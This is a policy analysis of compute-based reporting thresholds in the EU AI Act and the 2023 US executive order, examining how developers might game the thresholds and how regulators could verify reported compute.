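# Simple uniform thresholds for AI compute and reporting duties, and whether they reduce gaming by developers

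## Thresholds, training compute and what gaming means

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide which developers have duties such as notifying an authority, testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. Several use a threshold, a number that determines whether a duty applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) has extra duties once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a higher amount, and some US states now combine that higher amount with the developer's revenue. Tax, banking and employment law have used many such thresholds for much longer, and so have a longer record of compliance and evasion.

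A uniform threshold is a single cutoff on one measure that applies to everyone, with few or no exemptions. A tiered rule has several cutoffs, measures or exemptions, each with different duties. Supporters of uniform thresholds expect them to be cheap to enforce and hard to evade. Critics say the technology changes every few months, and they expect a single crude cutoff to cover the wrong models and reward developers who stay just below it.

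### Training compute

Most AI laws measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

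Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a usable figure. For most language models a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how the parameter should change takes about four more.

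Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated as six times the parameters times the tokens. That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 but well below the US threshold of 10^26. On A100s at their rated speed, the run would take about 200,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips for twenty weeks, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach that speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing at favourable rental prices, so this run would cost roughly $27 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. To stay under the EU threshold without shrinking the model, its developer would have to stop training at about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the planned data.

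A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to regulators. The companies that rent out the chips can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method of counting. They recommend counting only the main training run and leaving out later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen body of data), which usually adds about 1%. They consider the finer details unimportant because the largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year. That holds for the trend, but when a run lands within a few per cent of a threshold, those details can determine whether it counts as above or below.

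### What makes a rule simple

People call a threshold simple for at least four reasons: it has few cutoffs, uses few measures, grants few exemptions, or leaves officials little discretion to add or release a developer. A rule can have any one of these features without the others. The 2023 executive order used a single measure, operations, but had two cutoffs, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A law with one cutoff and no exemptions would look simple on paper, but if it let an official designate any model below the cutoff, a developer just under it would be quite unsure whether it was covered.

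Legislators add measures because each one has different weaknesses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities track risk better than training compute does, and that direct estimates of risk would be better still if they were more reliable. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but nobody knows that number before release. A second measure can therefore make the rule fit the risk better, but it also gives developers another quantity to manage.

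### Avoidance, evasion and doing less

Gaming means arranging to fall outside a duty while continuing the activity the duty was aimed at. A developer can restructure the training run, for instance by dividing it into stages that each fall below the threshold or by training on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). It can restructure the company by placing the training in an affiliate with little revenue. It can also adjust its disclosures by changing the method of counting compute, the model's label, or the official start date of training.

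Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which stays within the letter of a rule, from evasion, which breaks it. Suppose a developer wants a model that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^26. It is avoidance if the developer trains for 7.5 × 10^25 operations, closes the project, and opens a new one that starts from the first model's parameters, provided the law has no aggregation rule (a rule that adds related runs together). It is evasion if the developer trains the model in one run and reports 9 × 10^25. Settling for a smaller, weaker model is not gaming, because the developer has done less of what the law was aimed at. In all three cases, the regulator's register shows no model above the threshold.

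A developer that finds a better training method and reaches the same capability with a third of the compute may never have thought about the reporting threshold, but its capable model no longer has to be reported. This differs from gaming only in motive, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to observe.

### When gaming pays

The incentive fits in one inequality. Gaming pays when

D > L + R + p × F

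where D is the cost of the duty that the developer escapes, L the value of the capability it gives up (less any saving on computing), R the cost of restructuring, p the chance that the authority catches it and F the penalty. In pure avoidance the last term is close to zero, unless the law contains an anti-avoidance rule, one that catches arrangements made in order to stay under the line. In plain false reporting L and R almost vanish, and only the expected penalty stands in the way.

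An invented example shows how much the incentive to game a threshold depends on D. A developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold is 10^26. It could stay under the threshold by trimming the run a little and moving part of the remaining training into a formally separate run. This would cost $8 million in lost capability and $2 million for engineers and lawyers, plus an expected penalty of $1 million from a 5% chance of a $20 million fine, for a total of $11 million. If crossing the threshold only requires a report that takes $500,000 of staff time, the developer would save money by reporting. If it requires a licence that delays the product for months and costs $60 million in lost sales, gaming leaves the developer $49 million better off. To remove that gain through fines alone, with the same 5% chance of detection, the legislature would have to raise the fine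 from $20 million to $1 billion.

A light duty does not by itself prevent lying, though. With these figures, a false statement avoids $500,000 of work at an expected cost of $1 million, but lying would become profitable if the chance of detection fell below 2.5%. D can also exceed the cost of filling in the form. A report may expose trade secrets or bring an inspector who then demands more, and a developer will count those later costs too.

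Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold where a small step over the line brings a large jump in cost. Notches matter most to developers close to the line. If the line is 10^26 operations, a developer planning 1.05 × 10^26 can get under it by trimming 5%, and it loses very little by doing so if it had already chosen the size at which more compute was barely worth the price. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four-fifths of the run. Trimming should therefore leave an unusually large number of training runs just below the line. Researchers call this pattern bunching and use it as evidence of a response to a threshold.

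This makes tiers easier to defend than critics of complexity usually allow. If the hypothetical $60 million duty is split into six steps of $10 million, and escaping each step still costs $11 million, no single step is worth dodging. If it is split into three steps of $20 million, every step is worth dodging, and developers have a reason to game the rule at three places instead of one. Exemptions lack the advantage of small steps, because each one gives the developer another kind of exempt case to imitate. The developer will choose the cheapest, so R falls.

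### Rules, standards and literal compliance

Legal and economic theorists studied this choice long before AI. The usual starting point is *Rules Versus Standards* by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), which distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Legislators decide the content of a rule before anyone acts ("no faster than 90 kilometres an hour"), while a court or official decides the content of a standard afterwards ("no faster than is reasonable"). Rules take more work to draw up, but standards take more work each time a citizen has to guess what they require or a judge has to apply them, so rules suit conduct that happens often.

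On that reasoning, very large training runs were a weak candidate for a rule while only a handful of firms attempted them, but they become a better one as they grow more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Kaplow also insists that a law's level of detail is separate from when its content is decided, so a complicated law can be fixed in advance and a brief one left open-ended. He repeats the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). In the terms used above, lines, measures and exemptions are detail, while official discretion leaves content to be decided later.

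The case for crude limits comes from the economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), who argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that governments often cap or ban an activity, where textbook economics recommends a tax, because violations of a limit cost less to find. In their model, an enforcer gains A from a conviction and spends c to prove a case. Finding a breach of a quantity limit costs nothing, while finding an unpaid tax costs a further K. When A is larger than K + c, the tax works and gives the better result, since it lets the most valuable activity continue. When A lies between c and K + c, nobody looks for unpaid tax, so only the limit is enforced. Their example is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. An inspector enforcing a ban only has to drive past the shop, while one enforcing a Sunday surcharge has to establish whether the shop recorded Sunday's sales as Saturday's.

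Glaeser and Shleifer's argument applies less well to AI for two reasons. They compare a limit with a tax, so their model applies only by analogy to the choice between one threshold and several. A training run is also less visible than an open shop, and is easy to detect only if the data-centre operator keeps records and hands them over. Glaeser and Shleifer also admit that crude limits prompt people to find ways around them. When Mexico barred its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks did so anyway through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. But they argue that a more refined scheme may do even worse where enforcement is weak.

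Tax scholars have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of ingenuity. The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet called it creative compliance. Advisers study the wording of a rule and build an arrangement that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose, and more exact wording lets them do this more precisely. John Braithwaite, in *Making tax law more certain*, accepts that rules bring certainty in simple and stable fields. For complex and changing ones, he proposes binding principles, including a general principle against avoidance, with detailed rules that help apply the principles but give way to them in a conflict.

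This objection applies to a single bright line as well as to a detailed code, since an adviser can find the boundary in either. Braithwaite's remedy is discretion, which can be added to either. A count of operations is simple, but its relation to what a model can do is unstable, so under his theory a compute threshold would probably serve as an aid to applying some broader duty. This would sacrifice the certainty that made the threshold attractive and require officials skilled enough to use the discretion.

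### The dispute over compute in 2024

The argument about AI thresholds took its present form in 2024, between the US order and the first application of the EU Act. Heim and Koessler defended compute as the best available first filter because it is hard to game. With a given design and training method, less compute means a less capable model, so a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model. A benchmark score is much easier to adjust without changing what the model can do. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures risk. It correlates with a model's error in training, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and each correlation is loose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even if some small models beat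 larger ones.

Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She led the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Her examples include Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also argues that the laws are so vague about how to count operations that developers can exploit them. She recommends adjusting the threshold each year to the distribution of new models and using it alongside an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws heavily on her essay and describes how developers might game thresholds. A developer might hold down the share of biological data to avoid the lower US threshold, or limit training compute and recover the performance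 by other means. Cohere, which as a developer had an interest in where the threshold was set, presents these as possible consequences and reports no case of either.

Much of this evidence does not address the other side's argument. Hooker compares models by parameter count, but by the formula above, a small model trained on many tokens can use as much compute as a larger one trained on few. Hooker also compares newer models with older ones. This shows that a fixed threshold loses its meaning over the years, which Heim and Koessler accept; they class it as ordinary progress and would revise the threshold. The comparisons do not show that a developer can, at a given time, reduce compute without losing capability.

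*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from the same spring, is more relevant. It notes that banks under size-based rules still want to grow, whereas every AI developer already wants to cut compute because it is a cost, so a threshold reinforces an existing incentive. The same fact could also suggest less gaming, since firms that already use every compute-saving method they know have none left for getting under a threshold. But developers ordinarily use these savings to train a more capable model, and a heavy duty just above the threshold would give them a reason to stay below it.

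The defenders' case is weakest on capability gained after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. They would allow for these improvements when setting the threshold but not count them towards a model's compute total. The problem has since grown. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that extra compute at the time of use, called inference compute, can raise a model trained below the threshold to the level of models above it, though returns flatten and a model of GPT-4's class could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites Hooker's objection when it describes falling compute needs as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

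The two camps are closer than their titles suggest on what should happen above a threshold. Heim and Koessler want crude measures to trigger light, reversible duties and capability tests to decide anything more burdensome. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy but defends using it for registration, where a wrongly included developer loses little. It asks for careful cost-benefit analysis before any law restricts how developers may release a model. Even *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* would allow reporting at the highest levels of compute, to "give policymakers some peace of mind".

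## The 2023 US reporting order: one line at 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is the closest AI regulation has come to a uniform reporting threshold. Section 4.2 required a company to report to the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's revenue or number of users (Federal Register, 2023).

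The order set two other thresholds. The lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the genomes of viruses, but the order did not say what share of the data counted as "primarily". Under the other, anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power, if the machines were in one data centre and had network links of over 100 gigabits a second. A cluster that fast would need about 320,000 A100 chips, and at full speed it would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

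A developer with a model above the line had to report its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require a licence for training or give officials the power to stop a run.

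### From a survey to a quarterly rule

The order left the details to the Commerce Department. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey would make companies report "every time they train a new large language model", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have Warn US Government*. That was much broader than the order's threshold. However, Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under the bureau's existing regulations, nobody had to answer until the bureau sent them a survey. A developer unknown to the bureau could therefore pass 10^26 operations without having to file anything.

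The rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) would have required US companies, universities and individuals to e-mail the bureau every quarter about any run above 10^26 operations or any large cluster planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. After a quarter with something to report, the developer would have to report any new activity, or confirm there was none, in each of the next seven quarters.

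The reporting duty was so light that few developers would shrink a training run to avoid it. Commerce estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together and put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15". With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, while the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at the prices Heim and Koessler use. The Institute for Law & AI described the duty as little more than an e-mail or two every few months, which leaves out the follow-up questions but is right about the scale.

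The proposal also changed what the threshold applied to. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the proposal covered any "training run" above that amount and had no rule for adding runs together. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 7.5 × 10^25 operations would probably have crossed the order's threshold, but under the proposal it could have argued that neither run did. The bureau could have responded that the proposal defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, which the order did not mention. The wording still left room for dispute.

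Commerce also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which prevents a developer from halving its total by counting the pair as one. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, asked for more consistency in how companies measured the total.

### Who reported

No public record shows which companies answered the survey or what they told the government. The Commerce Department's account of the order's first year listed compulsory reporting by developers among the priorities it had implemented. But the law behind the survey, the Defense Production Act of 1950, keeps the answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. In July 2024 Aaron Holmes requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and others. The public page for his request, *AI disclosures*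 (Holmes, 2024), shows a reply from a Commerce agency but no company reports.

Companies' answers in 2024 probably concerned plans and clusters more than finished models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, noted that summer that no existing model passed the order's threshold. Commerce, citing public tracking by the research group Epoch AI, wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". With so few runs near 10^26 and no published figures, nobody could look for bunching, so the order provides no evidence either way on whether developers gamed it.

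President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the reporting rule was still a proposal. The Mercatus Center had argued that Biden stretched the Defense Production Act by using it to gather information, since the act traditionally served to increase production and stockpile goods. A successor, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, relies on voluntary oversight without licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

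### Checking a reported number

Suppose a developer reports a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and an official doubts it. The official could estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, but both counts would come from the developer. The official could instead estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed the chips reached.

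If invoices show 50,000 chips in use for 60 days, each rated at 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10^26, just above the threshold, and at 35% it is 9.1 × 10^25, just below. The invoices don't show the actual utilisation, so they can't establish whether the run crossed the threshold. They would still show that a claim of 2 × 10^25 is implausible, because more than nine-tenths of the chips' capacity would have gone unused.

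Cloud companies already log chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates possible checks by how close they are to working, therefore lists billing data among those ready for use. Software has also distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

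The main weakness is that each provider sees only what customers do on its own machines. The paper cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Providers could check customers' identities, owners and stated purposes, as banks do, and keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. But a customer could still hide the full amount by dividing the work among providers that didn't share their totals. Cloud records also don't help with a developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, because the same company would supply both the report and the records for checking it.

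The 2023 order took a limited step in this direction by telling Commerce to propose that US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, including customers who came through foreign resellers. The provision did not cover domestic customers. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a training run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and used a cluster in a single data centre that met the 10^20 speed threshold. The 50,000 chips in the example have a combined speed of 5 × 10^19, half that threshold, so a foreign customer could use them to pass 10^26 operations in two months without triggering a cloud report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that cloud reporting is operationally feasible, but an instruction to propose a rule is weak evidence of that.

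Declarations of clusters have the same gap, because the owner of those 50,000 chips would not have had to declare them. For a larger cluster, an official could multiply the declared speed by the time available to get an upper limit on the compute the owner could have used for training. That limit would be well above the true figure whenever the owner also used the chips to serve customers.

If a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, anyone can use the formula to estimate its training compute without a declaration. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips and buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI located the sites of only 15% of the chips,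 though it was looking only for large facilities. These figures can show that a company has enough hardware for many runs above 10^26, but not how it divided that hardware among its models, so outsiders cannot use them to determine whether a particular run was just above or just below the threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten also examine how large a data centre must be for outsiders to detect it. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One image classifier found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's site descriptions with the time each site would need to reach the order's two thresholds for models, assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

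| H100s at one site | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, visible to satellites | 9.5 months | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 3 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling | 79 years | 29 days |

A developer who wants to finish a 10^26-operation training run quickly needs a site large enough to be easily detected. A container of chips is enough for a run at 10^23, the order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so outside observation is close to useless there. Lowering a threshold to keep up with more efficient training therefore also makes compliance harder to check. The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able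 to detect smaller sites.

Hardware could in principle count the operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but they were designed for debugging, and a user can access them through the chip's firmware. Developing a tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Under another proposal, proof of learning, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector would then repeat a few stretches of the training and check that the weights change as recorded. Methods for doing this securely at the scale of a large run are still at the research stage. Inspectors can already visit data centres, but visits are labour-intensive and don't allow continuous monitoring.

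*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. In response to the Commerce proposal, Chaudhry's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended a confidential channel for company staff alongside a registry of chips, and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested a voluntary reporting route for employees and third parties. Staff may be the best check on a figure that is off by a few per cent, since they know the utilisation and the number of tokens, which invoices and satellite images do not show.

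### Training spread over many sites

Most of these checks work best when a large run takes place in a few large buildings. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in late 2024 that training may not stay that concentrated. His Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, starts from proposals to make data centres identify their customers. Such rules apply only above a certain amount of compute, to spare small customers. A developer can avoid being identified by dividing its training among several facilities so that none reaches that amount, and Ball thought three or four might be enough.

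Ball was cautious about whether splitting a training run across data centres would work. The machines must keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters, distance slows the exchange, and nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. But nearly every developer has ordinary reasons to want it to work. Large companies could draw power from several places, and universities could pool their chips. Ball therefore expected progress but didn't predict how much.

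His argument works against a threshold that applies to one building or one provider. The order's main threshold applied to the model, wherever it was trained. A company that spread 1.5 × 10^26 operations over ten sites still had to report them if it received the survey, and failing to do so would have been evasion. Commerce's proposal would also have made the cluster threshold harder to avoid by dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Sites joined by links faster than 300 gigabits a second would have counted together. But the proposal raised that speed from 100 gigabits a second, so it would have exempted clusters with links between the two speeds.

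Transformer considers a secret frontier run "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of eventually getting caught. This argument is persuasive for well-known companies, which Ball does not suspect either. He was thinking of some other actor, and the danger there depends on how large a model that actor could train on scattered machines.

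According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which also makes the traffic harder to recognise as training. Even with 15.6 trillion tokens, training a model of that size would take 9.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the order's main threshold. The paper takes its figure from earlier work, so larger runs may have followed, and that work does not settle whether the method can keep up with the frontier. On this evidence, a developer could not have used scattered machines to hide a run of 10^26 operations. The order's biological threshold was much easier to evade this way, since a run of 9.4 × 10^23 operations would be more than nine times that threshold.

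## The EU AI Act: what counts towards the compute line

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it can match the most advanced models, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The US order did not specify whether computation after the main training run counted. In the EU, the word "cumulative" suggests that it does, and a recital (an explanatory note that precedes the articles of an EU law) confirms this. It lists pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, as well as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model.

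Three examples are not enough for a developer to work out a total, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a 28-paragraph annex on counting compute. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, though the Commission does plan to revise the text as training methods change.

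The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. A provider that counts compute differently from the Commission therefore now risks a fine.

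### What the Commission counts

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially computation that directly updates its parameters. That clearly covers pre-training and fine-tuning. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, although developers now rely on it heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjustments count because they update parameters. The attempts should count too, because the model learns from them and because the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, even when the developer discards most of that data. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation used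 to generate all 100 counts.

A program's attempts at a task can use far more compute than the adjustments made from them, so it matters whether the attempts count. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as an extreme case. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both the search and the learning, since the games had little value for training any other program.

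Their study proposed counting computation in borderline cases if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. This test agrees with the Commission's list of examples in most but not all cases.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Excluded if other models could learn from it |
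| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Excluded | Excluded |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Excluded | Excluded |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Excluded, since they update no parameters |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Excluded | Excluded, unless the two models train each other |
| Building a model from several existing ones | Counts the training behind all of them | Counts only the largest in some cases |

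Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital supports the opposite view on private synthetic data. The Commission followed the recital but exempted public synthetic data, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public text.

The last row can make a large difference. Suppose a developer joins ten models of 9 × 10^24 operations each into a mixture of experts, a model made of specialised networks, only some of which work on any given input. Under the Commission's rule, the total is at least 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would start from the largest component, at 9 × 10^24, because joining models adds much less capability than the sum suggests. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way, and say they would reconsider if anyone did.

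Compute used in a failed experiment in making synthetic data does not count if the developer throws away the results, but compute used to generate rejected samples does count if the developer selected others from the same batch. A developer that generated ten batches and used one could describe the other nine as failed experiments, and the Commission could reply that they were part of a single selection. Only the developer's internal records would show which description was right.

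### One model, two totals

Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. If only pre-training counts, the model is 40% below the EU threshold. If all three count, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is 10% above it. Counting pre-training and only one of the other two gives 8 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

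Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run would leave the invented model without the extra duties. They gave that advice when later training usually added about 1% to the compute. Erben and colleagues, whose co-authors include Heim, estimate about the same share for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pre-training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But they also cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training, a shift they say they would probably not have expected a year earlier. Reinforcement learning makes up 27% of the total in the invented example, which is no longer far-fetched.

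The developer could still get back under the line without changing the model by publishing its synthetic data. That would arguably remove 2 × 10^24 operations from the count, leaving 9 × 10^24. Under the current wording, this would be lawful avoidance. However, competitors would get the data for free, which may cost the developer more than complying with the duties.

A provider may report an estimate that it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin would allow a report of 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the line, when the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it. A provider that knew the true total could not report the lower figure in good faith. But before training ends, it has to guess how efficiently the chips will run and how long reinforcement learning will continue, and it can choose low guesses for both. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions,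 so an official could at least challenge them afterwards.

### Four ways to lower the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that could give a developer a capable model with less compute counting towards the threshold. The guidelines came out after the paper and closed some of the gaps it identified in the EU rules. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

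**Fine-tuning** saves no computation in the main scenario, but a developer could use it to relabel some of the training. For example, a developer could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then use another 4 × 10^24 for general training and call that fine-tuning. The EU rule adds the two, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Starting a new project with the old parameters wouldn't lower the total either. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission considers a model's life to start with its first large pre-training run and to include later development. Other companies that modify the model have a separate threshold.

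Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, to spare the many people who make small adaptations. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They derive the 15% from the Chinchilla study of how language models improve with scale, in which a model's error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. The error varies by about 1% from chance alone, so they look for a drop of 2% as a sign of real improvement:

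0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% drop therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

That calculation is for additional training on general text. Targeted training can improve a model much more with much less compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after extra training worth about 2% of the original compute. A 15% exemption would leave this training out of the count. The Commission's annex has no such exemption, but counting the extra 2% would hardly ever push a model over the line. The EU rule stops developers from relabelling pre-training, but the compute total still doesn't reflect how much a small amount of well-chosen training can improve a model.

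**Model reuse** includes distillation from a parent model to a student and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents help a new agent learn, and the new agent may outperform them. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier agent to speed up the training of the next. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse cuts compute by a factor of up to about 10, but their evidence is mixed. Kickstarted agents matched agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, and by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

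Much of their evidence for language models concerns size. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the model it learned from, and Orca took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its two teachers. A small student shows a compute saving only if it is as capable as a model that would have needed more compute. The most direct comparison in the paper found that the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A tenfold saving is therefore better treated as the high end of a range.

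The EU rule leaves most of this gap open because the Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations and never releases it, uses 10^24 to generate private training data with it, and trains a student on that data with 3 × 10^24. The student's total is 4 × 10^24, well below the line. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a parent "incognito" and note that the method's success depends on whether authorities look for models kept inside the company.

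The exclusion has a practical reason, which is that the parent often belongs to another company that doesn't disclose its training compute. Even with full disclosure, according to Erben and colleagues, nobody knows how to calculate what share of a parent's compute has passed into its student. Pistillo and Villalobos would avoid that calculation by either covering every student whose parent is above the threshold or lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 for models made by reuse. Both remedies require the authority to find out which models a developer's model learned from, and Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data is hard to detect in a dataset, let alone trace to the model that wrote it.

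**Model expansion** starts with a small trained model, adds untrained parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76% across half a dozen studies of different expansion methods. One method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium, both small by current standards. The 76% comes from an image model, and the same study found a saving of only 39% on BERT-Base. These experiments do not show how much expansion would save on a model close to 10^25 operations.

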